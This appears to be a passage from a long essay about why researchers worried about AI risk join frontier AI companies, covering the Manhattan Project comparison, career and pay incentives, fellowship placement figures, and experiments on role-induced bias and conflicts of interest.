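The companies' best defence is that some safety work needs the most capable models. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people in the field on behalf of the research nonprofit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, said that experiments had become much easier and more useful because the models were much smarter, and that a few years earlier theory had often been the best anyone could do. He has an interest in believing this, but researchers can't study how a highly capable model deceives people before such a model exists.

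Staff can also change what a company promises. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company measures dangerous abilities, didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that posed a "critical" risk. In Saunders' account, a senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit not to release models in the two highest risk categories unless it could first reduce the danger, and the company agreed.

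This is an example of inside influence, reported by someone who later resigned and had no obvious reason to flatter his employer. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Outsiders might have won a similar promise through legislation, which the chief executive couldn't overrule, though that would probably have taken years.

Running a frontier company also helps its leaders get politicians to listen. Officials can't easily dismiss a warning about AI as ignorant when it comes from Hassabis, who has asked the US government to set up a standards body for frontier developers. Jamie Bernardi, whom McLean also interviewed, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm because ChatGPT let everyone see what AI could do and made policymakers pay attention. If he is right, ChatGPT's launch created some of the political concern that safety advocates now rely on.

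Competition limits how much a well-meaning company can spend on safety. Mallaby points out to Mounk that a company has a commercial reason to make AI safe, since customers don't want dangerous products. But much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who aren't customers, and a company that spends enough to protect them has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Mallaby suggests requiring every company to set aside something like 20% of the cost of a training run for safety research. This would help a careful company because its rivals would have to pay too.

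### What the critics say

Critics think the companies have made the danger arrive sooner. Five of the people McLean interviewed said that the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably bad. Daniel Filan, who was one of the five or held a similar view, compared them to oil companies. He said that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

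The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious, but it leaves out the founders' main argument. A barrel of oil does much the same damage to the climate whoever drills it, while a careful AI company might build a less dangerous system. Filan wasn't sure that working with the companies was a mistake. Environmentalists mostly put pressure on oil companies from outside, but he thought there had to be a balance between outside pressure and working with the companies.

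Three people said the field was too close to the companies. Researchers at these companies may want their employer to get to AGI first, and their contracts may limit what they can say about it. Adam Gleave wanted more independent voices, for example in universities. He also said the field's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

The interviews record what some people thought in 2023 and early 2024, and McLean asks readers to take them lightly. He chose people partly for diversity of opinion and seniority, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several interviewees criticised the institute. Five interviewees thought the companies were probably bad, but the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject didn't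 come up in every interview.

Other complaints were more common. Nine of the 17 people interviewed thought the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Richard Ngo was one of the 17 and repeated his charge that the field is structurally power-seeking, so the interviews don't independently support it.

Since then the companies have become far richer and their models far more capable. The same people might now be more worried about the race, or more impressed by the safety research, but nobody seems to have asked them again.

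### What would have happened otherwise

To settle the dispute, we would need to know what Google would have done without its new rivals. It was already well ahead in research. According to a count that Karpathy sent to Musk, Google submitted 83 papers to one leading conference in early 2018, while the strongest universities submitted 20 to 30 each. Google might have built powerful chatbots at about the same time, or it might have kept them unreleased for years because nobody was threatening its business.

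Sutskever argued in 2017 that progress in AI depended mainly on computing power. If so, any one company may have sped it up only slightly, because better chips were coming anyway. But companies decide how many chips to buy, and they buy more when a competitor shows what can be done with them, so one company could still have sped up progress by prompting others to buy more.

OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and Anthropic's were reacting to OpenAI, so without DeepMind there might have been no OpenAI or Anthropic. Another possibility is that Google would have bought a different lab, run by people who had never been to a lecture on AI safety.

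Even if we knew how much time was lost to the race, we would still have to decide how valuable that time was. If Hubinger is right that researchers learn most from capable models, they might have learned fairly little in an extra five years before such models existed, but an extra five years with capable models, before anyone built much more dangerous ones, could be very valuable. A race might bring the useful models sooner while shortening the time available to study them.

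The founders' emails are better evidence of whether urgency distorted their reasoning than anything that has happened to AI since, because a distorted choice can still turn out well.

### Why physicists stayed at Los Alamos

While he was at OpenAI, Saunders sometimes dreamed about being a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks many of the kind of people who join effective altruism would have joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, for fear that Hitler would get one first. His nightmare was that he would have joined too, and then learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing he had played some small part.

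Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He came to doubt that this justified his work, but he carried on unhappily because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*. If he thought there was a 1% chance of a German bomb, and that an American one would be needed to stop Hitler using it, he could reasonably have stayed. But the same reasoning would have kept him there at almost any chance above zero, unless he had decided beforehand what chance was too small to justify staying.

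In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

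Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he wanted to know why they stayed when it no longer applied. The most common answer was that they were curious to see whether their calculations were right before they argued about how to use the bomb. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

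He relied on conversations, some of them decades old, so his account is a poor guide to how common each motive was. It does suggest that people can join a project for one reason and stay for a quite different one. Fear of Germany could have been a good reason to join Los Alamos, and curiosity and ambition could still have kept people there after that fear had gone. An engineer who joins an AI company because it is the most careful one might likewise find other reasons to stay if it becomes less careful.

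His colleagues couldn't learn much from his departure, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss it. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, could resign from Anthropic in public, and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", Huamani reports.

Saunders thinks people who are racing should keep checking how close their rivals really are, or they may end up racing a rival they have only imagined. In the contest with China, for example, he thinks companies should have people tracking what Chinese developers are actually building, rather than justify speed by a vague fear of what China might do. OpenAI's founders identified a second rival early on. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's AI plans and suggested it might be another reason to change course. As with Groves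 and the Soviets, a new rival could become the reason to continue a project that had begun because of a different one.

The comparison fails in several ways. The physicists had one main rival and could eventually discover that it had failed, but AI developers have so many rivals that no single failure would end their reason to race. The physicists could also calculate some of the risks. Before the first test, they showed beyond reasonable doubt that the explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Saunders doubts that anyone can estimate the risks of AI so precisely, because no comparable theory exists.

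The danger is also different. A bomb doesn't choose its own target, so it made sense to care which government had one. With AI, people fear losing control altogether, so a careful winner is better only if it is careful enough to prevent that. Brockman made this point in 2018, when he wrote to Musk that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies.

Unhappy scientists at Los Alamos also had no way to start their own bomb project. Rotblat went into medical physics and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. When Anthropic's founders became unhappy with OpenAI, they could raise money, hire people and build the same kind of technology the way they thought it should be built, which gave OpenAI another competitor.

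## Why worried researchers join frontier AI companies, and how many do

Few people who worry about AI risk will found an AI company, but far more have to decide whether to apply to one. The reasons they give for applying are mostly about research, and someone could hold all of them without feeling any urgency about the risk.

### The case for accepting

Before starting on a frontier company's safety team, one researcher wrote out the arguments for and against joining. Access to models and computing power was near the top of the arguments for. Staff can test a new model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use it. They can also deliberately train models to misbehave and test remedies on them, or study how people could supervise a system that is better than they are at its task. The company's engineers, tools and money speed up this work.

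Access matters more for some projects than others. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that people without access do excellent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The models anyone can download are now about as capable as the best ones were a short time ago. But he thinks researchers need stronger models to learn whether a weak system can supervise a strong one. So an engineer who wants to do interpretability has less reason to join a frontier company than one who wants to study supervision.

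Research done inside a company may also affect its products sooner. Suppose a university researcher finds a better way to catch a deceptive model. Somebody at a company has to read her paper, believe it and change their plans. If she worked there, her manager would be responsible for persuading the company to use her method.

This argument gets stronger as timelines get shorter. Suppose an idea takes two years to reach a company's models from outside and six months from inside. If there is a 5% chance each year that it becomes too late for useful work, an idea from inside is only 8% more likely to arrive in time than one from outside. If the chance is 20% a year, the idea from inside is 40% more likely to arrive in time. A person who shortens her timelines therefore has a good reason to prefer the company, and any test of the claim about urgency has to allow for that.

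Skilled colleagues are another attraction. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who admits that his job biases him, thinks the companies' safety teams are good places to learn, especially for engineering. He also thinks it is extremely important that whoever builds AGI has a world-class team working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

Another reason to join is career capital. A company's name on a CV impresses investors and officials, and one former OpenAI employee has testified about AI safety before a US Senate committee. Some people also hope to influence the company from inside. One reader of a post against joining even recommended capabilities jobs. He argued that engineers who build the models see more of what the company is doing, and that managers can't dismiss their worries as easily as those of safety staff. He added that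 if a worried person turns the job down, someone who cares less will take it.

People already inside may be less hopeful. A commenter on *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* who had talked to staff at several companies found them generally pessimistic about changing the culture. These staff put more effort into standards that might one day become regulations, which the companies would find harder to abandon.

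### The case for refusing

In June 2025, a writer published the advice he had always given the several software engineers who asked him about working at a frontier AI company, which was not to do it. He mainly argues that these companies mostly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that none of them is on course to make superhuman AI safe. He thinks joining a safety team doesn't avoid this problem, because most of the companies' safety work either helps them develop the next model or makes it easier to excuse building it.

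Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is his clearest example. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which turned out to make chatbots good enough to sell. Kidd accepts the general point and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". But he draws a different conclusion, because he expects commercial pressure to produce AGI anyway and would rather have methods ready to make it safer.

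The June 2025 argument also gives reasons to doubt that a worried insider could warn the public. Companies will probably keep their most sensitive information for senior staff. A whistleblower can usually speak out only once, so she has to choose her moment and may wait too long. There may also be no single moment that looks alarming to outsiders. Others reply that OpenAI employees have already exposed bad conduct there, and that one whistleblower might make up for several colleagues who lose their nerve.

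He thinks anyone who can pass a frontier company's interviews is already good enough to do research elsewhere, without first learning on the job there. He recommends policy and technical governance work, or nonprofits such as METR.

Remmelt Ellen made an older version of the case in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He doubts that safety researchers can invent general methods of control as fast as their colleagues make the models more complicated. Their findings can help sell products or give other engineers ideas. Under competitive pressure, managers can also reassign a safety researcher after she joins and dismiss her if she refuses. And a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

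Ellen also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what any one person achieves. He says that if effective altruist organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would learn that the companies had broken their side of the bargain. 80,000 Hours, which lists such jobs on its job board, disagreed and said that even non-safety roles could be the best step for some readers.

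Ellen and the June 2025 post both assume that the companies' approach to safety will fail. In the discussion of the later post, one reader expected successful alignment to look like normal work on today's systems, with researchers closely watching how training affects a model's behaviour. Another found it odd to expect more of the same work to solve the problems it had created. He suspected that many people believe it will because that belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. The first reader had heard a similar charge against theorists, that they want a relaxing job at a nonprofit.

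I think the disagreement about methods explains more than the accusations do. Researchers who expect safety to come from experiments on large models will want to work where those models are, while those who expect the experiments to fail will see a safety team as being for show. You couldn't infer much about which view someone holds from how frightened they are.

### When a tiny improvement is worth a career

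One reader replied to the June 2025 post with the argument about raising a company's chance of success from 20% to 20.01%. With about eight billion people alive, that increase would save an expected 800,000 lives.

By the same arithmetic, lowering the odds by 0.01 percentage points means an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Another reader similarly objected that if nonprofits could solve the problem given enough time, a worker who improves a company's chances of solving it may still do net harm by leaving the nonprofits less time.

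Suppose, for illustration, that each extra year before superintelligence arrives would add two percentage points to the chance that things go well. An engineer whose work adds 0.01 points would then make things worse overall by taking the job if doing so brought superintelligence forward by more than about 44 hours.

An average employee might well stay under the limit. If 5,000 people contribute equally to the whole industry's pace, and superintelligence is five years away, one more person brings it forward by about nine hours. The good she does would then be about five times the harm. But safety researchers sometimes discover things that make models far more useful. A discovery that brought superintelligence forward by a month would do about 0.17 points of harm. Even a one in twenty chance of making one would cancel out her net benefit. The same discovery might also make models safer, which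 is why people still argue about RLHF. Kidd says he is undecided about it.

Much also depends on who would have the job otherwise. If the next candidate would do 90% as much good, the engineer adds only a tenth of the good she seems to. But the next candidate would also have hastened superintelligence, so most of the harm isn't hers either. People who say "better me than someone else" sometimes apply this reasoning only to the harm. According to the June 2025 argument, they need to assume that the engineer is no better than her replacement at making AI more powerful, that she is better at making it safe, and that she has no better way to help from outside.

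That last assumption matters even if the job does more good than harm. If she could add 0.02 points at a nonprofit, joining the company for 0.01 would be a mistake, although a less serious one than taking a harmful job. Someone who feels the gravity of the problem could easily stop calculating at 800,000 lives, without comparing the job with the alternatives.

### Pay, prestige and the shortage of junior posts

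High pay might draw an engineer to a frontier company even if they had never heard of AI risk. In the January 2026 interview, Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer there might earn around $350,000 and that many experienced safety staff earn over $1 million, though he had no private data. He said safety staff earn as much as their colleagues, so people give up money only if they go to a nonprofit. He estimated that research scientists at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, earn roughly $100,000 to $170,000. METR pays much more, but like other nonprofits it can't offer shares.

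Some people join to earn money they can give away. One participant in an online discussion said that safety-minded people who joined early held shares worth millions or tens of millions of dollars, more than they could easily have made elsewhere. The value of their shares doesn't establish that they joined for that reason or that they will give the money away.

Money seems to matter less at the start of a career. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in the programme without a stipend. But they answered knowing how it had turned out for them, and some may have seen it as a way into a well-paid job.

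Prestige is harder to separate from the research as a reason to join. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports which organisations participants wanted to see at a career fair. Of the 63 people in the programme, 23 answered, and their top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader thought government institutes, METR or new organisations would be better places for most of them, and asked whether something in the programme's culture explained the result.

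The programme's staff replied that most participants were working on topics whose leading teams were at the companies. The reader suspected that people also picked those topics because they wanted jobs at the companies. He also noted that MATS chooses its mentors, so it has a lot of influence over what its participants want. A newcomer who spends three months with a mentor from Anthropic learns Anthropic's methods and finishes with a reference from someone who works there. She could end up in a company job this way without ever feeling hurried.

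Good supervision is scarce everywhere. Kidd described OpenAI managers with 10 to 20 people each and a manager on an Anthropic safety team with 18, which supports the view that the companies aren't ideal places to train. But a beginner whose alternative is to work alone on a grant may be choosing between a busy manager and no manager.

Worried researchers also have few other places to work. In 2023, MATS acknowledged criticism that training programmes were producing more would-be researchers than there were jobs. Applications to MATS have been growing by about 50% a year, while Kidd cites an estimate that the field as a whole is growing by 25% a year. If both rates continued, the number of MATS applicants per person working in the field would double in about four years.

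Kidd compares this with applying to Harvard or Google. People they reject can try other famous universities and companies, but he estimates that AI safety has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, and he isn't sure it has a second tier. The best option for many rejected applicants may be a doctorate or an ordinary technology job. He recognises that this can be deeply unsatisfying for people who, like him, think AGI is near.

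The companies also create a large share of the vacancies. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and FAR.AI was doubling. With made-up starting sizes of 50 people for the Anthropic team and 20 for FAR.AI, Anthropic would add 100 posts in a year and FAR.AI would add 20. Qualified applicants with no preference between the two would then end up at Anthropic five times out of six.

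People have several motives at once. One alumnus in the 2024 survey planned to pause a doctorate and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and gave as reasons contributing to useful safety work, getting experience with frontier models, and building up career capital and savings. A sense of emergency might lead someone to pause a doctorate, but many students also do so when they get an excellent job offer.

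### What the placement figures show

Published figures on the alumni of training programmes mostly show whether they still work on AI safety. No programme seems to have published a full count of how many work at each frontier company, with safety teams counted separately from other staff.

The 2024 MATS survey covered people from its first four programmes and had 72 respondents, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (preventing harm from AI systems even if they have bad goals), and 29% did alignment research independently. A researcher on Anthropic's safety team and one at a small nonprofit would both count among the 49%.

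A 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. It implies about 157 eligible alumni, of whom 56 told MATS they were doing alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing alignment work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field or taken jobs their old mentors disapproved of may have been less willing to reply.

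In the same survey, one respondent (1.4%) was working on capabilities. The report described that person and two other alumni who gave the same answer but replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for safety-related startups, which doesn't sound like capabilities work. An earlier version of the report listed five people, but two hadn't finished the programme in time to qualify.

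Other figures from MATS are higher. Kidd mentioned 3.7% in the discussion of the winter retrospective, and added that one person had joined a capabilities team and moved to safety work as soon as possible. Someone at MATS has also said that eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities, which would mean about 10% were in capabilities if 80% were in safety roles. The same person thought the programme's benefits would still match its harms if it produced something like a hundred capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, because safety has so few people. Critics such as Ellen would choose a very different ratio.

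When recruiting for summer 2026 and again for autumn 2026, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. In another notice, it wrote "about 80% of alumni", without the date. In his interview, Kidd applied the percentage to all 446 past participants and said this group had permanent jobs, then explained that some were independent researchers living on grants. The version with the date is probably the most reliable, but MATS doesn't explain in any of these notices who counted or how.

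Counts of where researchers work can understate how many want to join frontier companies. In a smaller report, MATS found that 61% of participants who continued their research after one of its 2024 programmes were working full-time on AI safety within five months. The report's percentages fit a group of about 18 people. Most had aimed for a job at a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to get one and succeeded.

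The most useful outside figure comes from Christopher Clay, who collected 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships. He estimated that 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies, not counting the companies' safety staff. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to classify it, and he describes the results as rough.

His average also covers very different programmes. MATS accounts for 218 of the participants, but others came from fellowships in policy or journalism, where few people would be looking for engineering jobs. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would be about 14% of its participants in the dataset. The real figure for MATS is presumably between 4.5% and 14%, a range that includes the 10% suggested by the eight-to-one ratio.

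The 2025 count of the field has roughly the opposite gap, because it left out company staff who weren't on safety teams. Its 14% is a share of people working in the field, while Clay's 4.5% is a share of people who took a fellowship, so the two figures can't be added together.

None of the figures measures the effect of a fellowship. An evaluator who audited 17 training programmes found that none had published a comparison between its participants and the applicants it rejected. People who apply to these programmes already care about AI risk, and many of them might have gone to the same employers anyway.

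A more basic problem with using these figures to test the claim about urgency is that nobody recorded how much urgency these people felt. A programme could ask applicants for their timelines, ask separately how strongly they feel they must act now, and look at which jobs they apply for a year later. It should count applications as well as hires, since the companies reject most applicants.

One alumnus praised MATS for easing the "maladaptive urgency that is common for people getting into this still emerging field". That is one person's impression, but it fits the weak form of the claim and suggests that a steady income and good colleagues can make people calmer.

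### Alarmed people who stay out

The writer who always says no to engineers is about as alarmed as anyone in this debate. He thinks it is suicidal to build more powerful models without a reliable way to make them safe, so he concludes that people should stay away from the companies doing it. He thinks a worldwide halt is achievable because many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis could change what is politically possible. Ellen wants the field to stop endorsing the companies, and she urges insiders to expose wrongdoing before they become too powerful to restrain. Groups such as PauseAI campaign for development to stop, and some insiders, such as Jacob Coxon, resign.

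Alarm about AI risk can lead people to join frontier AI companies or to protest against them. Urgency alone doesn't explain why people join, because the companies' most determined opponents are clearly not the people who feel it least.

Refusals like these make stories from inside the companies much weaker evidence for the strong form of the claim, though they don't refute it. In a hypothetical group of a thousand worried people, 200 would join a frontier company if they felt calm. Urgency persuades 60 of the others to join and 80 of the 200 to refuse, so the companies end up with 180 people instead of 200. If a journalist interviewed all 180, a third could truthfully say that urgency had brought them there. The journalist might reasonably think the claim was true, having interviewed none of the 80 who refused.

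Placement data would also miss many of these people, because someone who goes straight from an ordinary job to organising protests never appears in a fellowship's list of alumni.

Some people are alarmed enough to call for restraints on the AI industry but still work in it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have now signed the call to pace AI development. Some may stay because they think it gives them more influence, and others may simply like their jobs.

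Mentors' ratings from the winter 2023–24 MATS programme allow a rare comparison between people closer to frontier AI companies and people further away. Mentors scored out of ten how strongly each participant was motivated by reducing AI risk. A five meant that the person might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. On average, mentors from frontier companies gave 78% of their participants a six or higher, compared with 90% for other mentors.

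This is the opposite of what you might expect if the people who cared most about the danger were the ones drawn to the companies. But caring about AI risk differs from feeling urgency, and choosing a mentor differs from choosing an employer. Company mentors may also have rated more harshly. Kidd thought that was probably part of the explanation, along with a real difference between the groups. A critic thought a real difference was much more likely. Either way, the ratings fit ordinary ambition at least as well as they fit the strong form of the claim.

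Alternatively, urgency may make people act on what they already believe about the companies. An engineer who trusts Anthropic's safety research would hurry to join the company, and one who doesn't would hurry to oppose it. Both would drop their slower plans, so the second step of the chain could hold for both even though only one joins a company. A study could test this by asking people what they think of the companies' safety work before asking how much urgency they feel. If this account is right, urgency should increase applications among people who trust that work and reduce them among people who don't.

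If the most worried people leave or never apply, the companies fill their posts with people who worry less, and the remaining staff may find it harder to object. Ellen would accept this because he would rather see less talented people join than have idealists make the companies look respectable.

The campaigners are seeking power too, since they need governments to act. They may depend on donors or want to stay on good terms with a friendly minister, but they don't draw a salary from the companies they protest against, so they can call for those companies to close without risking their jobs.

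## How working inside a company changes judgement and influence

An engineer who joins a frontier AI company gives up some of that freedom. She is paid by an organisation she may need to oppose, and she spends most of her week with people who also chose to work there. Both could change her judgement, which is the last step of the chain.

### What might change her mind

Her colleagues will probably be the first to influence her judgement. In her first few months, dozens of clever people explain to her why the company's approach is reasonable. She hears the opposing case less often, because many of the people who would make it best refused to join or have already left. Her colleagues' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they have read the same internal documents and spent years talking to one another.

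She also gets to know the people whose work she might have to criticise. She would once have seen a rushed safety test as a company cutting corners, but now she sees the work of a friend who gave up two weekends for it. She may also worry that if she objects to every launch, managers will stop inviting her to the meetings where they plan launches, so it makes sense to let small matters go. But she can give herself the same reason next time, because she can usually imagine a more important matter coming later.

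She also has her own past choice to defend. She may have turned down other offers and argued with friends to take this job, and if the company is reckless, she made a serious mistake. Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that ethical lapses tend to begin with small decisions where the principles are unclear. People then carry on to avoid admitting that the earlier decisions were improper. The paper's main example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its founder once refused to give a client a clean audit report, saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in Chicago. Decades later, the firm was telling new recruits that it was its clients' business partner, and shortly before the energy company Enron collapsed, the firm was preparing an advertising campaign with Enron as the model client.

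Moore and Loewenstein think self-interest usually works automatically, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. They borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of the result, which is that people ask "Can I believe it?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" of an unwelcome one. An engineer could apply these different standards to welcome and unwelcome safety evaluations without noticing. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

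Finally, companies pay partly in shares, which employees usually earn over several years. Someone who leaves early gives up the shares she hasn't yet earned, known as unvested shares.

Some of these pressures could keep her quiet without changing her beliefs. Legal protection might lead her to speak up in that case, but not if she had changed her mind, because she would then see nothing to report.

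### What taking a side does in experiments

People can start to favour the side they work for within an hour. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students took part in a mock US Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. The students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judges. Afterwards, they anonymously predicted which side would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than 20% of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

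The random assignment matters because real lawyers choose whom to represent, and those who take a case may already believe in it. Similarly, people who work at an AI company such as Anthropic may have applied because they already thought well of it.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of bargaining experiments that suggest how the bias arises. Two people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One plays the motorcyclist, who is suing for $100,000, and the other plays the driver. They have 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and their legal costs rise every five minutes. If they fail, the driver pays $30,560, the award a judge chose after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each player guesses the award and can earn a bonus for being close. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as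 the drivers'.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a version in which some pairs learned their roles before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and guessed the award. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this version in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. As in the original, pairs who learned their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success. If the effect is real, an engineer who studied a company's safety plan before she applied should be harder to sway than one who first reads it in her induction week.

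Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare local pay with districts that suited its case. Autor points out that this wasn't an experiment, and that negotiators may have chosen their comparisons for tactical reasons. Similarly, an AI company's staff can compare their employer with its most careless rival, or with the standard they would have demanded before they joined.

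The closest parallel to a company's safety researcher is probably an auditor, because the organisation she checks also pays her. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases that the rules didn't settle. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Excluding nine people who withdrew their answers, the first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. More experienced auditors did no better. The difference between the groups amounts to less than half an extra approval per auditor over five cases, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the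 consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Also, nobody was really paying them to please a client.

Two further experiments in the same paper tested whether money or friendship causes the bias. In the first, 112 members of the public formed groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an adviser for each. The advisers reported publicly to the buyer and seller, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if this estimate came close to that of a panel of experts, who had valued the company at $14 million. Despite this incentive to be impartial, the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

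The type of pay made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates. Advisers on a fixed fee favoured their own side even though they gained nothing by it. But each pay plan had only about 19 advisers, and the stakes were a few dollars. The result suggests that bias doesn't need a financial motive, but we can't infer from it how $2 million in shares would affect someone's judgement.

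In the other experiment, some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them in near silence, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The bias appeared again, and closeness had no significant effect on it. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. A few minutes of small talk is also a poor test of how years of working together affect judgement.

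The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the experiment on pay, the sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. Together, these effects would explain only about $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million. An engineer who says she has allowed for her employer's influence may be sincere and still have allowed for far too little of it.

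Telling people about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Spamann reminded half the students in two of his classes to answer as neutral observers, which had no detectable effect. In earlier bargaining studies, people who learned about the bias expected to see it in their opponent but thought they were immune. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that a job may change their views, but this warning may not help much either.

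A more specific task worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of a group of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Only one of these 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who bargained as usual. The average gap between the two sides' guesses about the award was under $5,000, compared with about $22,000 for the other pairs. The experiment was small, and the students may have guessed its purpose. But a safety team could easily try something similar by asking each member to write the best case against a launch before they discuss it.

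### When the insider knows better

An engineer may also come to trust her employer for good reasons. She can read unpublished test results and see whether managers cancel a launch when a test goes badly. If she joined believing that the company ignored its safety staff and then sees it listen to them, she ought to change her mind.

People should not expect new information to raise or lower their estimates on average, and this could help to distinguish its effects from bias. Suppose that before someone joins an AI company, she gives its safety plan a 30% chance of working. She thinks there is a 40% chance that what she sees inside will reassure her and raise her estimate to 60%. In the other 60% of cases, her estimate should fall to 10%, so that the average remains 30%. If she expects to become more favourable whatever she finds, either she should raise her estimate now or something other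 than evidence is going to change her mind.

This doesn't give outsiders a simple test. A hundred recruits at one company see much the same things, so if the company is better than its reputation, they will all come to think better of it. Comparing companies would be more informative. If recruits at OpenAI come to believe that OpenAI is the most careful company, and recruits at Anthropic come to believe the same about Anthropic, at least one group must be wrong.

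Researchers could also ask people again after they leave. An opinion based on what someone learned at the company should last, whereas one that came from loyalty might fade. But Spamann notes other research in which people stayed biased even after giving up their role, so a lasting opinion could come from either learning or loyalty. Those who leave are also unusual, since many leave because they disagree.

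The most useful thing an insider can do is explain what changed her mind. If she can point to a test that the model passed when she expected it to fail, other people can judge whether that was a good reason to change her mind. Often she can't, because the test is confidential. Outsiders then have to decide how much to trust her without knowing what she saw, and she may be frustrated when they don't believe her.

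### Shares and the right to criticise

A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his shares, which he couldn't yet sell, were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing about" what would happen to them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs because they were busy going to work. He may be right, but the advisers in the bargaining experiments underestimated even influences they had noticed, so the shares could still influence people who don't think about them.

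Owning shares is a fairly weak reason for an employee to keep quiet, unless the company can cancel them. Suppose she has shares worth $2 million, and her public criticism would lower the price by 1%. She would lose $20,000, which she might accept for the sake of a clear conscience. If the company cancelled her shares in response, she would lose the full $2 million.

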